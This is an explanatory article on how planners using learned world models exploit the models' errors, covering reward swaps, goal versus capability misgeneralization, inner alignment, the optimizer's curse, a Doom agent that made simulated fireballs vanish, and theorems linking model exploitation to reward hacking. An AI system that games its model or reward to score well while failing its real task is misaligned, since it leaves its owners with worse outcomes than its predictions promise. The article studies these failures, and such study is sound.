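# When a planner exploits errors in its world model: goal failure, capability failure, or neither

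## Planners, learned world models and swapped rewards

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a procedure that searches over possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and executes the best sequence it finds. A chess program can make these predictions from the rules of chess. Nobody has written down such rules for a warehouse or a kitchen, so engineers train a neural network, called a world model, on recordings of what a machine did and what happened next. The planner then uses this model to predict where each sequence of actions would lead.

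Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, note a narrower usage in model-based reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward with the help of a predictive model. There, a world model is a learned transition function plus a learned reward predictor. For studying how planners fail, it is useful to define a world model even more narrowly, as a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, with the reward kept separate.

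The reward function is the rule that scores states or outcomes. It is explicit when someone has written it down or when it is a separate component. Much of what follows depends on how independent that component really is from the rest of the system.

### From a camera image to an action

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for planning from camera images. An encoder, which is a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, converts the current camera image into a starting state and a picture of the goal into a goal state. The planner then samples many candidate action sequences. For each one, the world model predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction as input for the second, and continues to the end of the sequence. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The planner looks for the sequence with the smallest squared distance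 between the last predicted state and the goal state, which is the same as maximizing a reward equal to minus that distance.

Trying every sequence is out of the question. In PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into position, a plan consists of 30 two-dimensional movements, or 60 numbers. Most planners of this type therefore use the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search that samples sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples again around them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, describe the standard settings for PushT. One round goes like this:

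1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, which starts out broad.
2. Roll each sequence out in the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 10 sequences with the lowest cost and discard the rest.
4. Move the centre of the distribution to the average of those 10, and set its width to their spread.

As a toy example, suppose the plan is a single number, the length of a push, and the goal is 2 units to the right of the block. The model predicts that the block moves exactly as far as the push. The first round draws five values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1: −1.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. Their predicted distances from the goal are 3.1, 2.3, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.4. Keeping the best two gives a new mean of 1.25 and a new standard deviation of 0.35, and the second round samples from that narrower curve. The search quickly narrows around whatever scored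 well in the model.

The PushT planner runs 30 such rounds, so it evaluates 9,000 sequences for one plan. It then executes the mean of the last distribution, which may not be one of the sequences it scored. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, study released planners that also draw 300 sequences for 30 rounds but keep the best 30. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which applies the method to real robot arms, uses 800 samples and 10 rounds, and takes 16 seconds to compute each action.

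The robot can carry out the whole plan blind, or it can execute the first action or first few, take a new picture and plan again. Engineers call the second approach model predictive control. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, replanning raised the success rate from 0.74 to 0.96 on a task of steering through a door in a wall, and from 0.86 to 0.90 on PushT. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain that they replan because prediction errors accumulate along a rollout and a fresh observation resets them. Replanning helps with errors that build up gradually, but not when the first step of a plan breaks the robot.

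The search compares plans only by their predicted return, which is the total reward a plan earns in the world model's predictions. A plan's true return is the total reward it earns when the robot executes it. Tian and colleagues measure both (as costs) in simulation by applying the planner's scoring rule to the predicted final state and to the final state the simulator reaches. Because the rule is the same, any gap between the two comes from the world model.

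### Giving the planner a new reward

The recipe above does not require the world model to contain any information about what the score is for. An engineer can therefore do a reward swap, which means replacing the scoring rule and running the same search with the world model's weights unchanged.

Zhu's notation separates the environment's dynamics from the reward. The dynamics are a distribution p(s′ | s, a, e) over the next state s′, given the state s, the action a and the environment e. The reward is r_g(s, a), where g is the task. Only the reward depends on g, so changing the task does not change the dynamics. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the same point about learned dynamics models, which predict the consequences of actions independently of how anyone will later value them.

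A policy, by contrast, is a network that maps the current situation directly to an action. Reward shapes all of its weights together during training, and no single part of the finished network is the goal. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a policy runs without further search, then by the end of training it must already contain solutions for whatever tasks it will meet. A planner can compute a solution when it meets the task.

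In current work, a goal image usually specifies the new reward. Jia and colleagues describe visual world models as planning "without rewards", which is true in the sense that training uses none. At test time, the distance to the goal image serves as the reward, so changing the image changes the reward. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the encoder represents each image as 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, and the basic cost is the average of the squared differences between the two images' numbers, about 328,000 in all. The encoder and the world model stay fixed throughout.

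Rewards can also be swapped in the middle of a task. The model in *V-JEPA 2* that controls robot arms learned its dynamics from about 62 hours of video of one type of arm, with no labels for reward, task or success. To make the arm pick up an object and put it somewhere else, the researchers supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner pursued the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, using the same world model throughout. In tests at two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with cups and 65% with boxes. A policy that imitates human demonstrations and also takes goal images succeeded in 15% and 10%. These figures are rough, because there were only ten trials per object in each laboratory, but they show that swapping rewards can work on physical robots.

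The reward function may also be learned, in which case it is called a reward head. It is usually a small network that reads the world model's internal states. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore without any task reward and gave it reward functions only afterwards. Their algorithm first trains a reward predictor on the model's internal states to reproduce the given reward, then trains a policy on rollouts inside the model. The agent therefore does not plan when it acts, but its training relies on the same swap of rewards. A reward head can be wrong even where the world model is accurate, so it adds a second source of error.

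The separation between world model and reward is complete in the system diagram but less so in the trained network. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, observe that leading neural world models in reinforcement learning are generally task-dependent, because their internal representations stay tied to the training task. Their own model predicts reward only from a small set of symbolic variables, so new rewards over those variables need no new experience. Dropping reward from training, as the image-goal models do, removes one such tie, but the training data can create another. Zhou and colleagues note that a world model trained alongside a policy is accurate only in the region the policy visits. Whatever its architecture, a model trained on data from a robot photographing shelves will predict well around shelves, but a new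 reward may send the planner elsewhere.

### Capability failures, goal failures and inner alignment

If the world model supplies the skill and the reward supplies the goal, then a failure after a reward swap should be a failure of either skill or goal. Researchers who study how trained agents fail in unfamiliar situations call the first case capability misgeneralization, in which the system fails because it acts incompetently, and the second goal misgeneralization, in which it fails because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

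The standard illustration of both is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, and then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged and jumped as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization because the behaviour fits the goal "move right" better than the goal "get the coin", and nothing during training distinguished the two. The reward function was correct throughout, since it gave 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else.

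When capabilities misgeneralize in the same game, the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues produce this failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

More varied training data reduced the goal failure. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it wherever it was placed.

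The label matters for safety. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous than capability failure, since an agent with intact skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. They also say that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward. Their CoinRun agents were plain policies, with no planner and no separate reward component, so they had to infer the goal from behaviour, for which they give a formal test. In a planner, one can inspect both the world model and the reward, and the rough correspondence is harder to maintain.

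Inner alignment is a related idea. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a training process that produces a network which itself searches over options by some objective. Inner alignment is agreement between the network's objective and the one it was trained on, while outer alignment is agreement between the training objective and what the programmers intended. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Training rewards it for reaching doors, but it may learn to search for red things instead, which would go unnoticed until it was put in a maze with doors of another color.

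In that case the trouble arises because training finds the second objective and no programmer specifies it. A planner with an explicit reward is also an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but anyone can read its objective, so there appears to be no room for a hidden one.

### The robot and the glass door

A small invented example challenges this picture. A warehouse robot has three actions in its start state, and each leads to a state in which the robot then stays. It can turn to the shelves and photograph them, take the corridor and make its deliveries late, or drive at a glass door between it and the delivery point. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. A state that gives a reward of r per step from the next step onward is therefore worth 0.9r + 0.81r + 0.729r + ... = 9r.

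The old reward gives 0.7 per step for photographing shelves and 0 for anything else. The new reward gives 0.6 per step for late delivery, 0.9 for early delivery and 0 for anything else. The world model is right about the first two actions, but it wrongly predicts that the third, driving at the glass door, leads to early delivery. Driving at the door breaks the robot, which receives 0 reward from then on.

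| Action | Predicted result | True result | Old reward: predicted return | Old reward: true return | New reward: predicted return | New reward: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph shelves | Shelf photographs | Shelf photographs | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the corridor | Late delivery | Late delivery | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Drive at the glass door | Early delivery | Broken robot | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

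With only three actions, the planner doesn't need CEM. It compares the three predicted returns and picks the action with the largest. Under the old reward it correctly chooses to photograph shelves, and the model's error about the glass door doesn't affect that choice. Checking returns alone wouldn't reveal the error either. Early delivery and a broken robot both earn zero under the old reward, so predicted and true returns agree for every action, including the third. To find the error in advance, an engineer would have to compare predicted states with real ones in a place the robot had no reason to visit.

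After the reward swap, the planner compares predicted returns of 0, 5.4 and 8.1, and drives the robot at the glass. The true return is 0, while the corridor would have given 5.4. Replanning cannot help, because the first action is already fatal. The world model has the same error as before, and only the reward has changed. The failure also depends on the size of the delivery reward. If the reward for early delivery had been 0.5 per step instead of 0.9, the predicted return for driving at the glass would have been 4.5, and the robot would have taken the corridor despite the same false prediction.

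The example is artificial, but planners do make such mistakes. In one simulated task that Jia and colleagues examine, the model predicts that the planner's chosen action will open a door, but the door stays half open.

It is hard to say which component is at fault, or what kind of failure this is. The search correctly found the maximum of the values it was given. The reward ranks the outcomes as the owner would, with early delivery above late delivery and both above a wreck. The world model is wrong about one action in three, but it was just as wrong when the robot was doing its old job perfectly. The robot's behavior resembles that of the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, since it heads efficiently for a definite place where there is no reward. But the robot has the right reward and a false prediction, which sounds more like a lack of skill.

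## How a planner comes to exploit errors in its model

The glass-door robot had only three actions, and its model happened to be wrong about the one that mattered. A planner that samples 9,000 plans is more likely to include some that its model is wrong about. A world model is usually most accurate near its training data, but nothing confines the search to that region. In its first round, CEM draws from a broad distribution, so many of the sampled sequences may be unlike anything in the recordings. The planner then ranks all of them by predicted return, which is the true return plus the model's error. Tian and colleagues observe that some plans are predicted to do well because they are good, and others only because the model is too optimistic about them. The ranking doesn't distinguish between the two, so the top-ranked plan is disproportionately likely to have an error in its favour.

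Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses a plan because the model overrates it, so that the predicted return is high and the true return is low. This results from picking the plan with the highest return among many imperfect estimates, and it requires no intent.

### The optimizer's curse

The statistical part of this explanation comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that this selection alone should make the chosen alternative turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each alternative average out to zero.

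In their example, which the EA Forum's entry on the optimizer's curse quotes, three alternatives are each worth 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. This disappointment is harmless, because the other two alternatives were also worth 0.

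When the true values differ, the disappointment shrinks, but the decision maker may not pick the best alternative. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had put the disappointment at 0.22 instead of 0.54.

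A planner compares far more than three alternatives. Suppose that N plans are equally good and that the model's errors about them are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives a bound on the average error of the winner:

expected overestimate ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

The blog post *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) gives a short proof of the bound. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error, and that sum averages N·exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2. This expression is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives the bound σ√(2 ln N).

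The bound is about 3.4σ for the 300 candidates in one round of CEM and about 4.3σ for all 9,000 candidates in a full search. Both figures are somewhat high. Nobel's more refined formula, which assumes independent errors, gives a typical maximum of about 2.7σ for one round and 3.7σ for the full search.

The formula is best read as a rough guide to how much a single round of random sampling can inflate the estimate. By this formula, thirty times as many candidates add only about one σ to the overestimate, but CEM doesn't draw its 9,000 candidates independently. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, which lowers the maximum, since 300 copies of one plan offer only one chance of a lucky error. However, each round samples around the winners of the last. If an early winner scored well because of an error, later rounds search near that error and may find plans that the model overrates even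 more. The errors of those plans no longer average zero, so the bound doesn't cover them.

### Larger errors on unfamiliar plans

The formula also assumes that errors are equally large for all plans. When they are larger for unfamiliar plans, a few of those plans can get the highest scores. Suppose that a planner scores 300 plans, all with a true return of 0. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 290 plans that resemble the training data and 1 for the 10 that don't.

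The best of the 290 familiar plans will typically score about 0.3, and the best of the 10 unfamiliar ones about 1.5. If the errors are independent, an unfamiliar plan scores highest about 99 times in 100, although only one plan in 30 is unfamiliar. Even if the unfamiliar plans are worse, with a true return of −0.5 each, one of them still scores highest about nine times in ten. The planner tends to choose unfamiliar plans because most of the large overestimates are among them, not because it is designed to prefer them.

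Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the curse with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate toward what was expected beforehand. If past experience suggests that returns vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the adjusted estimate is the raw estimate multiplied by 0.09/(0.09 + σ²). This reduces the familiar plan's 0.3 to 0.27 and the unfamiliar plan's 1.5 to 0.12, so the familiar plan wins. If σ were the same for every plan, the adjustment would lower the estimates but leave their ranking unchanged. The adjustment can therefore improve the planner's choice only if the engineer knows where the model's errors are large. The basic planner makes no such adjustment and ranks plans by their raw estimates.

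### What a reward swap adds

Acting on a plan can also correct the model. Suppose the model overrates a plan, the robot executes it, and the engineers add the disappointing result to the training data. The next version of the model will probably predict that plan's outcome better. Repeating this loop tends to remove overestimates, because the planner favors plans that the model overrates. It does little to correct underestimates, because the planner never tries a plan that looks bad. It also does little to correct errors about places that the reward gives the planner no reason to visit.

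After many rounds under one reward, the model may be very accurate along plans that are good under that reward and along plans that looked good but turned out badly. Its errors remain elsewhere. When the reward changes, different plans look good, and some of them may run through regions that planning under the old reward never tested.

The warehouse robot could photograph shelves for years without ever recording a collision with the glass door. If the old reward had depended on something on the far side of the door, the robot would have driven at the glass early on. That would have destroyed the robot, but the model could then have learned from the crash.

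If the engineers also freeze the model, its errors remain after the robot has acted on them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper by researchers in Edinburgh and at Stanford, contrasts this with model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns directly from trial and error. The paper points out that a learned model is uncertain where data is scarce and that no comparable trial and error corrects the resulting mistakes.

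Data gathered without any reward isn't biased toward plans that score well under one particular reward. But an early, well-known experiment showed that a planner can still exploit errors in a model trained on such data.

### The Doom agent that made fireballs vanish

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive games.

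The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then used CMA-ES to train a controller, a small policy with 1,088 parameters, entirely on these predictions. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that, like CEM, samples candidates and shifts its sampling toward the ones that score best. The finished controller didn't plan when it acted, but CMA-ES had selected it by predicted return, just as CEM selects a plan.

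In early experiments by Ha and Schmidhuber, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from shooting any fireballs in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move so that it disappeared. Neither tactic works in the real game. The researchers explained that the model only approximates the game and sometimes generates sequences that break the game's rules. The controller also received the predicting network's hidden state, which they compared to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. They expected that a policy that exploits the model's errors would fail in the real game, usually because it visits states far from the training data.

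Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by adding noise. The second network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulated game samples from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 games in the real environment. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the spread after the ± sign.

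| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | not applicable | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived for almost the maximum time in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the game than in the model, because the noise had made the model harder than the game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), also reports this controller's game score of 1,092 as its headline result. More noise made learning too difficult, and the score in the game fell to 753.

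Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing the temperature by those scores would have meant picking 0.10, which gave the worst controller. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find that 1.15 was best.

Exploitation doesn't explain all of these failures. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model fail to shoot whatever the controller does. Every policy then earns a nearly perfect predicted return, so the search has almost no basis for favoring policies that dodge. Making fireballs vanish is a clearer case of exploitation, because it depends on particular movements that the search discovered.

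Researchers had written about controllers exploiting a model's uncertainty since at least 1996, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits Ha and Schmidhuber's work and a 2019 paper with establishing the phrase "model exploitation". *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom case, describes an agent that exploits its model as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network".

### When two models disagree about which policy is better

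*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this idea into a mathematical definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π when the transition model T determines what follows each action. By Definition 1, two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a task, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

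In other words, the two models rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders. If T is the real environment and T′ is the learned world model, someone who relies on the world model will prefer the worse policy. The definition also covers planners, since a plan is a policy that fixes its actions in advance. The paper bases this definition on an earlier one for reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward but badly on the intended one. It also proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking.

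Definition 1 concerns how the model ranks policies, not how accurately it predicts their returns. A model that overrated every policy by exactly 10 would be inaccurate but not exploitable. The optimizer's curse concerns the accuracy of the chosen plan's estimate. The plan's actual return can fall short of that estimate even when the planner has chosen the best plan available.

The definition also depends on the reward, because the "task" is everything except the transition model, including the reward function and the discount factor. Under the old reward, the warehouse robot's three actions have returns of 6.3, 0 and 0 in both the model and reality. The rankings agree, so the pair is unexploitable. Under the new reward, the corridor has a return of 5.4 in both, but the glass door has a return of 8.1 in the model and 0 in reality. The rankings of these two actions are now reversed, so changing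 the reward has made the pair exploitable even though the model and the world are the same as before.

In the extreme case, the reward can make the transition model irrelevant. If the reward depends only on the action, and the policies' actions don't depend on the state, every transition model gives the same returns.

### Why some disagreement is almost unavoidable

Corollary 1 of the paper applies to any policy set that contains an open subset. Such a set includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. On these sets, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two models rank the policies the same way or one of them is trivial, meaning that it assigns all policies the same return. The Doom model at a temperature of 0.10 comes close to being trivial.

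The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. Under each transition model, one direction of change raises the return fastest. If the two models' directions differ at some policy, then some small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after the change form an inverted pair. If the directions coincide everywhere, then all policies must have the same order of return under both models. This last step is the hardest to prove.

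Corollary 2 shows that the inversions can occur even among policies that a sensible search might return. The result still holds if the set contains only policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or only policies that choose one action in each state with a high probability short of certainty. It also holds for the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. But if the margin is measured in true return, policies within it differ in true return by at most that margin, so the inversions among them may be small.

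An inversion does harm only if the planner's search returns the policy that the model wrongly ranks higher. For example, if the reward for early delivery is only 0.5 per step, the robot takes the corridor, but the model is still exploitable. Suppose another policy takes the corridor one time in ten and otherwise photographs the shelves. This policy beats driving at the glass by 0.54 to 0 in reality, but loses to it by 4.5 to 0.54 in the model. The inversion is harmless because taking the corridor every time beats both policies in the model and in reality.

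The corollary also may not hold for a finite set of plans, and it did not hold for the robot's three actions under the old reward. The paper gives no general test for when this happens. Its theorems cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it leaves continuous environments, which include most work with robots, for future research.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Definition 1 counts an inversion of a millionth of a point the same as a wrecked robot. The paper therefore introduces ε-exploitation, which requires both gaps to exceed a chosen threshold ε:

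J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε

Theorem 2 shows when this can't happen. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and it defines the model error δ as the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the models assign to each next state. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no possible next state in common.

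The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter when the discount factor is γ. No policy set contains an ε-exploiting pair if the effective horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Suppose the model's worst error is one percentage point of probability (δ = 0.01) and the designer tolerates inversions of up to ε = 1. The first term is then 2, and the square root is √((1 − 1)² + 4/0.01) = 20. The safe horizon is therefore (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

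The formula comes from a bound on how far a policy's predicted and true returns can differ. With an effective horizon of h, that difference is at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

An inversion can exceed ε in both models only if the errors for the two policies add up to more than 2ε. That is impossible if neither error can exceed ε, so the safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε. For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, as expected.

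A simple case reaches this limit exactly. A machine earns 1 per step as long as it stays in its starting state. One action always keeps it there, while the other has a 1% chance per step of sending it to a dead end where it earns nothing. The model swaps the two actions. With an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action is actually worth 11 and always choosing the risky one 10, but the model predicts the reverse, so both gaps are 1.

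Errors accumulate quickly over longer horizons. With the same 1% error and an effective horizon of 100, the bound allows an inversion of about 50, or half the largest possible return. The paper also gives a cruder, more memorable rule that an effective horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) is safe. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, that gives 10 steps instead of 11.

The theorem does not rule out exploitation in the warehouse robot's case. The model predicts early delivery, but the robot actually breaks. These outcomes have nothing in common, so δ = 1 and the formula reduces to H = 1 + ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, so the theorem only excludes inversions larger than 9. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two of the robot's actions could differ by more than 9 anyway. The actual inversion has a true gap of 5.4 and a predicted gap of 2.7. Both gaps must exceed ε, so the pair is ε-exploitable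 for every ε below 2.7.

Planning less far ahead wouldn't stop the robot from driving at the glass either. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gaps are smaller, but the glass door still has a higher predicted return (0.9) than the corridor (0.6). The glass door's true return is 0, while the corridor's is 0.6, as predicted.

One bad prediction makes the robot's δ 1, however accurate the model is elsewhere, so a low average error on test data doesn't establish a low δ. A high δ doesn't imply a large inversion either. In a three-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, the paper compares several pairs of transition models on a simple family of policies. The largest inversion was 0.66 for a pair with δ = 0.81 and 4.35 for a pair with δ = 0.64, while the theorem's limits were 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. How much a planner can lose depends on which transitions the model gets wrong and on the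 value of their outcomes under the current reward.

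## The case for calling it a capability failure

An engineer would repair the warehouse robot by correcting its world model so that it predicts what happens when a robot hits glass. The reward would stay the same because it already ranks the outcomes as the owner does. Those who call this a capability failure think the repair is enough to show that the robot had the right goal and lacked a piece of knowledge.

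### The faulty component names the failure

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use almost exactly this kind of system to explain why the difference between capability and goal misgeneralization matters. Their planner has a learned transition model and a learned reward model, which correspond to the world model and the reward head. They argue that improving the transition model would likely reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

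The passage implies, but does not state, a rule for classifying failures. A failure is one of capability if the transition model is at fault, and one of goals if the reward model is. The passage also suggests a test, correcting the world model and seeing whether the behavior gets better or worse.

The warehouse robot passes this test easily. Once the model predicts that driving at the glass door breaks the robot, the predicted return of that action drops from 8.1 to 0, and the planner takes the corridor instead, which has a true return of 5.4.

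A second robot has the opposite defects. Its reward head scores a wreck beyond the door as an early delivery, at 0.9 per step. Its world model wrongly predicts that the glass will hold and the robot will stop in front of it, earning nothing. The robot takes the corridor because these two errors cancel. If an engineer corrects the world model, the robot predicts the wreck, scores it at 8.1 and drives at the glass.

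| Robot | True return with the faulty world model | True return with the corrected world model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 0 (drives at the glass) | 5.4 (takes the corridor) |
| Biased reward head | 5.4 (takes the corridor) | 0 (drives at the glass) |

Both robots can end up in the same pile of broken glass, but a repair that saves the first would destroy the second. This is the best practical argument for labelling a failure by the component at fault. An engineer who mistook the first robot's crash for a goal failure would spend time on a reward that was already right.

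Ngo and colleagues also locate the goal in the reward model when they describe PlaNet, a 2018 agent that plans much like the CEM planners. If PlaNet's reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, they count those representations as its goals. Its transition model can have many errors without containing a goal.

They support their claim about repairs with reasoning, hedged with "likely" and "could", and report no experiment testing it. They also describe such planners as a source of intuitions, then give a broader account that covers networks without separate parts. The rule works only if one can inspect the two components separately and identify the faulty one.

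### What a system is trying to do

A second argument for the capability label is based on motives. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may still misunderstand an instruction, or not know enough about the world to recognize that an action has a bad side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned in Christiano's sense.

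The robot's mistake is of the second sort. In Christiano's own example, an AI buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. He still calls that behavior aligned, because the AI is trying to do what the person wants and is mistaken about what that is. The robot is arguably a clearer case, because it made a false prediction about glass and isn't wrong about its owner's preferences.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano calls this property "intent alignment". His stereotypical bad case is a system working at cross purposes to humanity, one trying to make paperclips while people want to flourish. A robot that breaks itself on the way to the delivery point is not working at cross purposes to its owner.

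Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what a motive is in an AI system. He warns against equating a system's incentives with the objective that shaped it, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness without giving them the aim of maximizing it. That warning applies less to a planner, because a planner computes the reward of every candidate plan and acts on the result, rather than only being shaped by reward during training.

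Christiano's distinction supports the claim that the false prediction about the door is no evidence of misalignment, but it doesn't show that the robot is aligned. An aligned assistant in his sense would also try to find out what the person wants, and would ask about apples and oranges if the question seemed worth asking. The robot maximizes a fixed score and would go on doing so if its owner changed his mind.

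He also has a practical reason for keeping the definition narrow. A broader one would include problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need totally different techniques. Teaching a network about collisions seems to be one of these problems. It requires better data and better prediction, and reinforcement learning researchers have worked on it for years without mentioning motives.

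### Planning as overfitting

A learner overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning in an estimated model can go wrong in the same way.

In machine learning, a program picks the model with the lowest error on the training data from a class of candidates. If the class is too rich for the amount of data, the chosen model fits noise. In planning, the candidates are policies, and the planner picks the one with the highest return in the estimated model. Jiang and colleagues proved that the planning horizon controls how rich this class is. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so (barring ties) the same policy is best whatever the transitions are. As the discount factor rises, more policies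 could be best under some set of transitions. When it is near 1 and some states offer less reward than others, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies could be best, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The planner can therefore use a smaller discount factor γ than the factor γ_eval by which its owner judges the results. Suppose the model comes from n samples of each action in each state, the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and R, and Π is the set of policies that could be best at γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the true return lost by trusting the model is at most

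R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √(ln(2|S||A||Π| / p) / 2n)

The first term is the loss from shortsightedness, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from the model's errors, and it grows with γ. More data reduces only the second, so a planner with more data can look further ahead for the same loss from model errors.

The bound's numerical value is useless for small datasets. With 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, 20 samples per action and 95% confidence, it allows a loss of more than 11,000 at γ = 0.99, when no policy could lose more than 100. The bound is still useful because it predicts that an intermediate γ is best, and this pattern appeared in the experiments at realistic amounts of data.

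In one of them, Jiang and colleagues gave the planner the true rewards and estimated only the transitions, from 2 to 20 samples per action. They evaluated each policy in the estimated model and in the true environment, using γ_eval = 0.99. As the planning γ increased, the policies always did better in the model, but in the true environment they improved up to a point and then got worse. Since the rewards were exact, errors in the transition model caused the whole gap, so this is a capability failure by the component rule.

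The main experiment used 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions. The planner estimated both rewards and transitions from 5 to 50 recordings of ten random actions each. The best planning discount factor rose with more data, but its average stayed below 0.7, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100.

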